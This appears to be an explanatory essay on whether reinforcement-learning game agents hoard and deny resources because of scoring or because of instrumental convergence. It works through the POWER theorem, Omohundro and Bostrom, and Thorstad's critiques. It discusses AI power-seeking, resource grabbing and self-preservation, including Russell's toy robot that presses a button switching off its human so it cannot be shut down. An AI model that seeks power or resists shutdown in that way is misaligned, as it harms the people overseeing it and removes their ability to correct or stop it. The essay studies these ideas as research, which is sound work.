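# Do game-playing AI agents hoard and deny only because the rules reward it?

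## What game agents do and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error against a numerical score. These agents have matched or beaten strong human players at chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft II. In strategy games they gather resources and cut off their opponents, and some writers on AI risk offer this as early evidence that capable agents will seek resources and power whatever their goals. The usual reply is that agents do this because the games reward it.

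On the rules reading of the results, game agents hoard and deny because the scoring rewards it. The convergence reading is that they do so because resources and weakened rivals help with most goals, and a strategy game is one place where this can be seen.

### How a game agent learns

A game-playing agent moves through a series of situations, called states. In each state it takes an action, the game moves to a new state, and a reward function written by the designers turns what happened into a number. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. Training typically starts with a policy that plays more or less at random, then adjusts it over many games so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

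Much of the reward in a long game arrives late, so designers also set a discount rate, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, and training pushes the policy towards a high total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a win 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of a win now. With γ at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003 per cent. This matters for hoarding, because gathering resources costs time early and pays off late, and an agent with a low γ has little reason to bother. At γ = 0, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, point out, the best possible policy simply goes for the highest reward at the next state.

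A single win or loss at the end of a long match gives a beginner little to learn from, so designers often add reward shaping, extra rewards for intermediate steps such as capturing a piece or mining ore. Shaping speeds up learning, and it can also reward agents for gaining a resource that isn't part of the game's victory condition.

In self-play, the learning algorithm controls more than one of the players, so the agent practises against current or earlier copies of itself, and its opponents improve as it does. The agent therefore comes to face the strategies that work. If raiding an opponent's ore wins games, for example, the agent soon faces opponents that raid, and a stockpile that would have been pointless against a passive player starts to make sense.

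### Hoarding and denial

Hoarding means collecting or keeping more of a resource than the task requires. Denial means acting to reduce a rival's access to resources or ability to act.

In an invented game, two agents, Red and Blue, share a yard with twenty planks. Each agent has to build a raft from five planks and cross a river within 200 steps. Red is hoarding if it piles up twelve planks, and denying if it throws planks into the river or blocks the yard's only gate while Blue is outside. Piling up sixteen planks is both hoarding and denying, because it leaves Blue only four, too few for a raft.

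"Hoard" and "deny" describe what an agent does, not why it does it. Whether they apply also depends on the task. If a raft takes five planks, an agent with twelve has seven to spare when the game asks for one raft, but only two when it asks for two rafts. Much of the argument about real games is over what the task was.

### Two meanings of "drive"

The idea that agents will gather resources for almost any purpose began as a claim about advanced AI in general, not about games. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) listed resource acquisition among several tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He called them drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

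Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), its only goal is to win as many games as possible against good opponents. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so acquiring both becomes a subgoal. The goal of winning doesn't rule out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. He adds that acquiring resources early lets a system use them for longer and denies them to others.

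The best-known formulation of the idea is the instrumental convergence thesis in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because achieving them would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's examples of these convergent instrumental goals are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He argued that even a tiny goal could lead to open-ended acquisition. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering material to check and recheck its count, as long as doing so had no significant downside and it had nothing better to do.

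Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower has to resist. He pointed out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, though filing one avoids trouble and so serves almost any plan a person might have.

If the tax in his example were abolished, people would stop filing. Similarly, a drive in Omohundro's sense, if it is purely a means, should disappear when it stops being useful. "Drive" also has a stronger sense, for which "standing disposition" is a clearer name. A standing disposition is a learned tendency that continues when it no longer raises reward, as if a person kept completing forms for a tax that no longer existed.

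People who argue about game agents often switch between these two senses, and the same experiment counts differently under each. If Red stopped collecting planks as soon as extra planks stopped helping, that would be good evidence against a standing disposition. It would not be evidence against Omohundro or Bostrom, who claimed that resources are useful. And if an agent hoards because hoarding wins the match, that is no evidence of what it would do once hoarding stopped winning.

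### How games entered the argument about AI risk

Some arguments about AI risk draw directly on games. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide and seek among movable objects, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of them. The paper argues that tool use had become an instrumental goal for these agents, and that because power and resources are often instrumental goals too, more intelligent agents might come to seek them without anyone intending it. The step from tool use to seeking power and resources is an analogy, since the hiders built what they needed for hiding and the example contains no hoarding.

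Turner and colleagues' paper is mainly mathematical. It proves that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open, and it uses old Atari video games only to illustrate convergence. Avoiding the character's death helps an agent that is trying to finish the game. It also helps an agent rewarded for curiosity, meaning it gets a bonus for meeting things it has not learned to predict. The two agents share an intermediate behaviour despite having different reward functions in the same game, which is the kind of evidence that would support Bostrom's thesis. The evidence is thin, though, because the behaviour is survival and involves no resources or rivals. The game's designers also decided that death would cut off everything else an agent could do.

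In a passage that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around. This would involve both hoarding and denial. But the conjecture concerns optimal policies, the best possible ones for a given reward function, whereas a game agent has only the policy that its training happened to reach. Turner and colleagues leave extending the conjecture to learned policies for future work, and trained game agents are an obvious place to try.

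*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how training could produce a lasting disposition. It mentions StarCraft II only as a capability milestone and relies on evidence from simpler games. In one, from work by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, but keys outnumbered boxes in the test. The agent kept competently collecting keys, though most of them no longer opened anything. In another set of experiments, by Pan and colleagues, language models played text-based social games, and the models tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

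Ngo and colleagues predict from the general pattern that an agent trained on a wide range of tasks may come to pursue resources as a goal in its own right, because many real tasks require resources and training would repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. They add that what earns reward across many training tasks will tend to be useful later for roughly the same reasons. On this account, the disposition forms because the rules reward the behaviour in task after task. Showing that some game rewards hoarding therefore does not by itself refute their argument, which requires that such rewards be common across tasks and that the behaviour persist when they are removed.

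### The objection

The objection to reading much into game results has two parts. First, winning a strategy game takes resources. Players use ore to build soldiers and soldiers to take the map, so an agent that gathered no ore would be bad at the game. Second, when one side's win is the other's defeat, starving an opponent is another way to earn the same reward. Neither part depends on the more familiar complaint that people who worry about power-seeking machines are picturing them as human, a complaint for which Turner and colleagues cite the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, among others.

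*Instrumental convergence bounty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offered $100 for a real example of instrumental convergence. It excluded the strategy game Civilization IV, where taking over the world is "the intended correct outcome", and asked for a case with a correct solution that did not involve maximising power. A commenter replied that an example need not be surprising, that resource acquisition is a central example of instrumental convergence, and that AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent, therefore qualifies. The two sides use different criteria, and each is partly right. Gathering ore in order to win is instrumental, but winning is a single goal, and "convergence" refers to many goals.

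Bostrom's argument leaves some room for the objection, because his case for unlimited acquisition concerns an agent with no serious rival. He allowed that when agents compete with others of similar power, further acquisition may often not be worthwhile, and he wrote that strategic considerations complicate the matter in ways nobody yet fully understands. Self-play puts an agent in that kind of competition. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues nearly the opposite, that competition gives an agent an incentive to control even resources useful only to its opponents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A game that one player can win by eliminating everyone else offers that chance in every match,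 but most work outside games does not.

### Three things "rewarded by the rules" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, and we can illustrate all of them with the yard of planks by changing only the scoring.

Suppose Red earns one point for every plank in its pile when time runs out. Planks are then a scored resource, meaning that having them adds directly to reward. If Red ends up with all twenty planks, that shows that training worked. Strictly speaking, this is not hoarding, because the task is to have planks and no number of them is more than the task requires.

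If the first agent across the river now gets +1 and the other gets −1, the game becomes zero-sum, because the players' rewards always add up to zero. Planks earn no reward themselves and are useful only for building. But Blue's opponent is rewarded when Blue loses, so throwing Blue's planks into the water leads to reward almost as directly as building a raft.

In the last version, each agent earns one point for its own crossing, whatever happens to the other. This is an own-score game, meaning each player's score depends only on what it obtains itself. Red earns nothing for piling up twelve planks or stranding Blue, but either might still help it cross. Planks could break, and Blue cannot take planks from Red's pile if it cannot enter the yard. Hoarding and denial in this version would be purely instrumental.

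Even then, the behaviour would normally survive training because it raised Red's reward on average, so the rules could be said to reward it in a loose sense. In that sense they reward nearly everything a trained agent does, which makes the rules reading almost unfalsifiable. It also removes the disagreement with the convergence reading, which holds that hoarding is a means to reward. To make a definite claim, a defender of the rules reading has to mean that the game scores the resource or the rival's loss, or at least that the behaviour's usefulness is a quirk of this particular game.

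Real cases are rarely clear-cut. The entry that won the LessWrong bounty was a version of the chess engine Stockfish whose author had changed its hand-set values to reward only moving its king up the board. When it searched just a few moves ahead, it advanced the king at once, but when it searched further, it mostly attacked the other side first to make the advance safe. This looks like denial in the service of an odd and harmless goal, but the author had left checkmate at infinite value, so the score still rewarded defeating the opponent.

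Four questions about the evidence follow, and each of them separates the readings at a different point.

- Is the resource scored? Where it is, gathering it tells an observer about the reward function and very little about agents.
- Does denial need zero-sum scoring? Agents that cut off rivals in own-score games would take away the second half of the objection.
- Does the behaviour appear under different goals? Bostrom's thesis stands or falls here, and no single game with a single reward function can settle it.
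- Does it outlast its payoff? Only an answer to this one bears on whether game agents have a drive in the strong sense, and a "no" would leave the weaker claim standing.

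## The view that the rules explain the behaviour

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for this view, but parts of it appear in separate places. The person who offered the LessWrong bounty ruled out a game whose object is conquest. In 2019, two scientists argued that machines have no urge to dominate unless people build one in. Much of the rest comes from papers about cooperation between AI agents, which argue that researchers focus too much on games of pure conflict.

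Supporters of this view argue that winning a strategy game takes resources, and that when there is only one opponent, hurting them is worth as much as helping oneself. They add that people designed and chose games that work this way, so games are a biased sample of situations. They also argue that an agent that has learned only one task is poor evidence about agents with other goals.

Only part of the case for discounting hoarding and denial depends on scoring. The rest would still apply in a game where neither the resource itself nor a rival's loss earned any reward.

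### Why a rival's loss counts as a gain

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines a player's value as the discounted reward it can expect from a given state, given how everyone plays. For player 1 that is

V₁ = E[r₁(0) + γr₁(1) + γ²r₁(2) + …]

where r₁(t) is player 1's reward at step t and E is the average over chance events and the players' own randomness. Player 2 has a value V₂ of the same form. In a two-player zero-sum game r₁(t) = −r₂(t) at every step, and putting −r₂ in place of r₁ gives

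V₁ = E[−r₂(0) − γr₂(1) − γ²r₂(2) − …] = −V₂

Anything that lowers the rival's prospects therefore raises the player's own by the same amount. Suppose Red and Blue have an even chance of winning a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no draws and no discounting. Both players' values are 0. If Red throws some of Blue's planks in the river and Blue's chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, Blue's value drops to −0.2 and Red's rises to +0.2, though Red has gained no planks.

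A training algorithm doesn't need to do this calculation. If throwing planks in the river tends to come before a win, the agent will learn to do it more often.

Garrido-Merchán works through a small example with two states and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. Player 1 can guarantee itself 4.737 from the first state, however well its opponent plays. Under one pair of fixed policies, where the opponent's is poor, player 1 gets 6.711. The opponent could have held it to 4.737, so the opponent loses 1.974 by playing badly, and player 1 gains the same amount. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) notes that with zero-sum rewards it is enough to treat the opponent as trying to minimise the agent's return. In such a game, an agent trained only to do well and an agent trained only to make its opponent do badly have the same objective, so we can't tell them apart by watching them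 play.

People who invoke "zero-sum" tend to overlook the limits of this result. It holds only if both players discount future rewards at the same rate. Reward shaping can also break the equality, for instance by giving Red a small reward for each load of ore without an equal penalty for Blue. Finally, the result concerns the rival's prospects, which can stay the same when its possessions shrink. For example, Red gains nothing by burning planks that Blue would never have used.

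It also needs exactly two players. With a third, Green, the rewards can still add up to zero, but then V₁ = −(V₂ + V₃), so Red may spend its time wrecking Blue's raft while Green collects the whole benefit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that adding a third player usually gives at least two of them a reason to cooperate, if only against the other one.

### When denial pays

Most situations lie somewhere between zero-sum and own-score. Suppose Red's reward is its own score minus λ (lambda) times Blue's score. An act of denial costs Red c points of its own score, and lets it capture x points it wouldn't otherwise have had. It also costs Blue L points. Red's reward changes by x + λL − c, so denial pays when

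x + λL > c

At λ = 0, Red's reward is its own score. At λ = 1, it is Red's score minus Blue's, and if Blue's reward has the same form, the game is zero-sum.

Each plank carried out of the yard is worth one point. Red can block the gate for a while, but it then collects three fewer planks (c = 3) and Blue collects six fewer (L = 6). If the yard never runs out of planks, Red gains nothing from the ones Blue missed, so x = 0. If planks are scarce, Red might later collect five of the six Blue missed, so x = 5.

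| Scoring | Planks | x | λL | c | Change in Red's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (λ = 0) | Plentiful | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Own score (λ = 0) | Scarce | 5 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| Difference (λ = 1) | Plentiful | 0 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Difference (λ = 1) | Scarce | 5 | 6 | 3 | +8 |

When planks are plentiful, the scoring determines whether blocking the gate is a good move. It wastes time when λ is below ½ and is a good move when λ is above ½. If an agent blocks the gate of a yard that never runs out of planks, the rules explain its behaviour very well.

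When planks are scarce, blocking raises Red's score under both kinds of scoring. It would still do so if the game penalised Red by less than a third of a point for each point Blue lost. If Red and Blue shared a combined score (λ = −1), blocking would instead lower Red's score by 4 points. Denial therefore doesn't require zero-sum scoring. But when there is nothing to capture, it benefits an agent only if the scoring gives the rival's loss enough weight to outweigh what the agent gives up by blocking.

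Zero-sum scoring isn't always enough to make denial worthwhile either. In a game with four players, each rewarded for its own score minus the average of the other three, the rewards still add up to zero, but each point that one rival loses adds only ⅓ of a point to a player's reward (λ = ⅓). When planks are plentiful, Red gives up 3 points to make Blue lose 6, and Blue's loss adds only 2 points to Red's reward.

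The formula also shows that zero-sum scoring explains denial better than it explains hoarding. A pile of planks hurts Blue only if Blue then runs short. When there are enough planks for everyone, λ gives no reason to hoard, and a large pile needs another explanation, such as a score for planks or a later use for them.

When λ is 0, the argument that the rules explain the behaviour can therefore no longer rely on the game being zero-sum, and it depends entirely on whether x exceeds c. One commenter on the LessWrong bounty guessed that two StarCraft agents, each rewarded only for gathering, would eventually fight over the map, which is the case in the second row of the table. Experiments with a game called Gathering varied how scarce a resource was to test whether trained agents behave as that row predicts.

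### Drives that nobody put in

The claim that machines have only the drives people give them comes from *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but doesn't supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They added that some intelligent animals show little interest in dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate.

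The article's argument extends easily to game agents, though it isn't about them. If people give an agent the goal of defeating an opponent, it is doing what they asked when it tries to dominate that opponent. Self-play also brings back something like natural selection, because training favours policies that beat their rivals.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed on Facebook. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that under the optimal policy the robot presses the button, however small the risk, even though it has no built-in hatred or survival instinct.

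Russell's claim holds only if the risk of being switched off outweighs the delay from pressing the button. Suppose fetching the coffee takes n steps and earns 1, and the human switches the robot off along the way with probability p. Pressing the button first removes that risk but adds one step. Going straight for the coffee is worth (1 − p)γⁿ and pressing the button first is worth γⁿ⁺¹, so pressing is better when p > 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the risk has to exceed 1 per cent. "However small" is right only if the extra step doesn't reduce the value of the reward. This is x > c again, where x is the gain from the extra chance of delivering the coffee and c is the loss from the delay. The robot earns nothing from the human's loss, so λ is 0.

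Zador objected, in effect, that c is much larger in practice, because humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, which would make attacking people a bad way to get coffee. Russell replied that he had only described the best policy in his model as defined. Both points are sound. Russell showed that denial can arise in an agent that does not value it for its own sake, which the article had seemed to rule out. Zador's objection concerns how often this would happen.

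LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He accepted that self-preservation can arise as a means to a goal but denied that it would be a lasting disposition, so his reply does not answer Omohundro or Bostrom, who expected agents to protect themselves as a means to their other goals.

He also argued that designers could prevent the behaviour by adding simple terms to the objective, and compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. In the own-score game with scarce planks, a penalty of more than 2 points for blocking the gate would stop Red. But somebody has to foresee the move and set the penalty high enough, and the designer of a competitive game has no reason to penalise blocking the gate, because it is good play.

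LeCun's remark that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives" than built-in objectives is harder to assess. For an agent that plays optimally the remark is wrong, since a subgoal matters exactly as much as it contributes to reward. For an agent that learns by trial and error it could be right, because a payoff many steps away is harder to learn from. LeCun cited orangutans as non-social animals that don't seek dominance, but this example doesn't settle the question. An animal that lives mostly alone has few rivals to dominate, and the article itself says that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, which is what x > c would predict.

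LeCun and Zador's point about where goals come from would still be true in a game where the resource is unscored and λ is 0. But it wouldn't count against the convergence reading, according to which agents would gather and deny there as a means to some other goal. A defender of the rules reading can still say that Russell invented the human, the off switch and the button, and that a world built to reward denial is weak evidence about other worlds.

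### Games as a biased sample

The same complaint applies to games in general. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* considers the 144 games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. In the overwhelming majority, the players have at least some interest in common. Yet many of the field's most celebrated results come from games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft.

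The paper also counted citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort work on multi-agent problems into conflict, mixed motives and common interest. Work on pure conflict received about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers.

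The sorting was rough, as the paper acknowledges, and citations only show what researchers pay attention to. The 144 games also don't show how often each kind of situation arises in life, and the paper states only a belief that pure conflict is rare in the real world. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) also calls zero-sum games rare, and explains their popularity by ease of analysis rather than realism. Two-player zero-sum games are easier to analyse because each player has an optimal strategy that guarantees it a certain value whatever the opponent does.

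Scoring is only part of the bias. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that designers refine many games over years to guide how people acquire skill, and that researchers find these games appealing because they elicit and reward complex behaviour. In a typical strategy game, resources buy the means to gather more resources, and no courts stop a player from taking someone else's. A bad reputation usually has no consequences once the match is over. All of this raises x or lowers c, and would do so even if the designers removed every point for resources and for harming rivals.

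The bias argument therefore still largely holds in a game with an unscored resource and λ at 0. It is less clear how far it applies outside games, where scarcity and fear of rivals are common and can produce similar behaviour without zero-sum payoffs. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of countries that would all prefer peace but end up in arms races and pre-emptive wars because they fear their neighbours. An arms race closely resembles hoarding, and a pre-emptive war is a form of denial. Games may well exaggerate how often such behaviour is advantageous, but it is hard to argue that they are its only source.

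Games don't always push agents towards expansion either. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2021 competition based on NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Agents for the game commonly train on its score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, making no progress towards the game's objective. This supports the view that the rules explain the behaviour, because the agents followed the score even where it led away from that objective. It also fits poorly with the expectation that capable agents expand by default, since a safe source of points was enough to keep these agents in the early levels.

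### One game, one goal

The last argument applies however a game is scored. Bostrom's thesis is about many final goals and many situations, and a game with one reward function supplies only one final goal. Playing it a million times or adding more games adds situations, but the goal hardly changes if every game rewards victory. Someone who studied a thousand drivers on their way to Leeds would learn that petrol is useful for getting to Leeds. They might reasonably guess that it is useful for getting elsewhere, but their evidence for that would come from knowing about cars.

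David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad thinks the second is much harder to establish, because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He writes that money would help with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

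Trained game agents show what an agent does as well as what would help it, so they provide evidence on the harder half of the question. But they are an easy case, because a typical game agent's reward function contains nothing like Thorstad's concern for other people. The agent has no reason to avoid a move that helps it win, except the move's disadvantages within the game. Games are therefore a poor guide to agents with several goals, even if they are a good guide to agents with one.

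This argument would still hold if Red piled up planks and blocked the gate while earning a point only for its own crossing, and nothing for planks or for Blue's failure. That result would refute the claim that denial needs zero-sum scoring, but Red would still have only one goal. To answer the argument, an experimenter has to keep the yard the same and change what Red earns reward for.

The argument explains why a single game can't confirm convergence, but the same reasoning means that a single game can't refute it either. The argument gives no reason to think that Red would leave the extra planks alone if it had a different goal.

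## The view that games show a general pattern, and its critics

Someone who holds the convergence reading can accept that the rules of strategy games make resources useful. Ore is "instrumental" if it helps a player get something else, and the rules of any game determine what helps with what, much as chemistry determines that petrol will run an engine. The dispute is about how many aims besides winning ore would serve. If nearly any player in the same game would want ore, whatever their aim, then the designers' decision to reward victory explains very little, since most other rewards would have led to the same mining and raids.

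Trained agents also add to the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. When an agent rewarded only for winning learns to mine and expand, this shows that agents can discover useful means by trial and error, without anyone pointing them out. A single case can't show that other goals would have led to the same behaviour. Several people have tried to settle that question with mathematics.

### Counting the goals that favour an option

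Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and they measure how much of it each state gives an agent. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function that gives a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward an agent could collect from state s onwards under R. E is the average over reward functions drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like a reward per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

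Suppose every state has its own random reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A dead end, where the agent can only stay, has a POWER of ½, the average reward. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, it can pick the better of two rewards, so POWER rises to ⅔. With n such states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

Suppose Red is now at a fork. The left path leads to a hall with two rooms and the right path to a hall with three, and Red must enter one room and stay there permanently. The left hall has a POWER of ⅔ and the right hall ¾. If Red maximizes only its average reward over a very long time, it should go to the room with the highest reward. Each of the five rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best three times in five.

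This answer depends on how we draw the rewards. If every draw put all the reward in the leftmost room, going left would always be best, and the left hall would have more POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by taking any reward function and counting every way of assigning the same numbers to different states. Say the two rooms on the left are worth 9 and 1, and the three on the right 4, 3 and 2. Red should then go left. But there are 120 ways to assign those five numbers to the five rooms, and the 9 is on the left in 48 of them and on the right in 72. The same count holds for the largest of any five different numbers. "Most reward functions" in the theorem therefore means most rearrangements of each reward function, so the theorem doesn't require guessing which reward functions are likely.

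The general proof pairs the two left rooms with two of the right rooms and swaps their rewards. Every reward function that made Red go left becomes one that makes it go right, so those favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right. In the 24 rearrangements where the unpaired right room holds the 9, Red goes right both before and after the swap, which accounts for the difference between 48 and 72. The pairing works whenever one option contains a copy of everything the other offers. In general, it guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger option as the smaller one, not that the ratio is three to two.

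Being switched off is the extreme case, because it usually leaves an agent in one state with no way out. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but ignoring the score. If a ghost waits on the left, moving left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible end states open. Most reward functions then favour avoiding the ghost over the long run, although most of them are nothing like the real game's score. Supporting the convergence reading for games requires this kind of argument, which holds the game fixed, varies the scoring, and works out what most scorings favour.

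Turner and colleagues' result does not yet cover hoarding or denial. It might extend to hoarding, since Red can end up with a raft if it has five planks, but with twelve it could end up with a raft and a hut. However, they proved nothing about stockpiles, and their claim about accumulating resources remains a conjecture. On denial, they wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. Researchers have since explored this question in experiments with two agents.

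### What the theorem takes for granted

The proofs assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that plays perfectly. StarCraft II hides most of the map, and no trained agent plays it perfectly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but still expect the main conclusions to hold.

How well an agent plays can change which choice is usually best, as one of Turner and colleagues' examples shows. The example resembles the fork, with two end states on the left and three on the right, but two of the right-hand ones can each be reached only by one exact action, and the number of possible actions is about ten billion digits long. A perfect player finds those actions, but an agent that learns by trial and error almost certainly won't. In practice, that agent has two end states on the left and one on the right, so if rewards are random, going left is best two times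 in three. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for such cases, based on the best policy that the agent knows. It suits game agents better, because a stockpile gives options only to an agent that has learned what to build with it.

A move towards more POWER isn't always better, either. In another example, one move leads to a state with a POWER of ¾, from which the agent can reach any of three end states. The other leads to a state with a POWER of ⅔, from which it can reach only two of them. An agent that wants one of those two should take the second, more direct route, so the move towards less POWER is the right one two times in three. Gathering resources often involves this trade-off. A large stockpile keeps more options open, but an agent that already knows what it wants to build loses time by gathering it.

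The theorem also treats a reward function as the agent's goal, a view Turner himself came to reject. In 2023 he warned that reward functions are not goals and that the main role of reward is to guide how the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. He still thought the mathematics was correct, but he called one of his own follow-up results practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He pointed readers to later work that does not assume perfect play.

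This matters for game agents because a trained network doesn't use its reward function while it plays. It repeats the kinds of behavior that training strengthened, whatever the situation. It could therefore fail to gather resources when a perfect player would, or keep gathering when a perfect player would stop.

### Taking what one does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, start from resources instead of options. They divide the world into regions, and at every step the agent chooses an action in each one. It can spend resources from a common pool to make more actions possible. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total value.

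Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent generally has no reason to leave alone a region it is indifferent to, meaning one where nothing that happens changes its total. Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that gives back everything it borrows and produces something new. For example, solar panels take energy to make but eventually generate more. If the agent has no other use for what the plan borrows, adding a cheap lunch can't lower its total, because extra resources only add possible actions. If the best overall plan includes an action that the agent can't take without those resources, it has a positive reason to get them, wherever they are.

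Suppose Red doesn't care what happens in Blue's half of the yard, which contains planks. Red has an idle cart, and a spare raft would improve its chance of crossing, so it takes the planks. Blue can no longer build anything, though Red gained nothing from that and wasn't trying to cause it. Hoarding alone can therefore lead to denial in an own-score game when the rival depends on what the hoarder takes.

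Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion about people. In their model, a powerful agent leaves undisturbed the places where humans live only if it values the state of those places as an end in itself. It trades with others only while trade brings in more than force would. They were answering writers who expected advanced AI to be cooperative, and one who thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would ignore us.

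The argument shows less about hoarding than it may appear to. In the model, a chance to gain resources never leaves the agent worse off, but it may not help. When extra planks would improve nothing, Red may take them or not, so the model predicts hoarding only when the surplus has some use. The model also makes gathering very easy, because the agent acts in every region at once, only the final state counts, and no rival fights back. In a strategy game, a worker that is mining can't also be scouting, and time spent on expansion gives the opponent time to attack. In terms of the earlier condition x > c, where x is what the agent captures and c is what it gives up to capture it, Benson-Tilsen and Soares mostly consider cases in which c is close to zero. They say their results support Omohundro and Bostrom only insofar as such simple models apply to reality.

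### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by David Thorstad, distinguishes what would help an agent achieve a goal from what the agent will pursue. He writes that arguments for catastrophe also depend on agents pursuing so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, and most people pursue money in that way, but hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. He thinks most people would find that prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

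A game agent that eliminates every opponent has gone as far as its world allows, but it had no other goals to hold it back. Defenders of the convergence reading can reply that their claim about games doesn't depend on agents causing a catastrophe. If Red takes sixteen planks, that is evidence that spare planks were useful for its purpose, even if it doesn't show what Red would do with far more power. The reply is fair, but defenders who make it can no longer use the games as evidence of catastrophic risk, as some writers on AI risk wanted to.

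Thorstad's objections to the counting theorem are more damaging. He imagines adding an option called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the other options offer, so by the logic of the theorem most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad offers two responses. We could accept the conclusion, in which case we could make power-seeking agents harmless simply by telling them about Dreamland. Or we could say that any sensible agent would regard the dream states as much the same, but then the number of states isn't what matters, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force as well.

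At the fork, for instance, if the three rooms on the right are identical and always carry the same reward, Red is effectively choosing between two rooms on the left and one on the right. Going right is then best one time in three instead of three times in five.

A defender of the theorem can count only the differences that could plausibly matter to a goal. This seems right, and it works in some cases, such as Pac-Man, where being alive allows for states that differ in many ways. But this defense requires knowing something about the goals. A pile of eleven planks and a pile of twelve are different states, and an agent rewarded only for crossing the river has no reason to prefer either.

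Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real goals from rearranged ones. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes somebody who would rather rob her than help her, but it doesn't follow that he was close to being that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her would create many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are likelier than others. But they add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward seeking power in some harmful way.

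I think the best reply would be to stop counting rearrangements. Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of final goals, and the goals people give to machines, such as building, delivering or selling things, mostly take materials, money or time. This version of the thesis is about the tasks that exist, so it doesn't need goals to be random. It could be tested in a game by training agents on different tasks under the same rules. However, it could no longer predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals are completely unknown.

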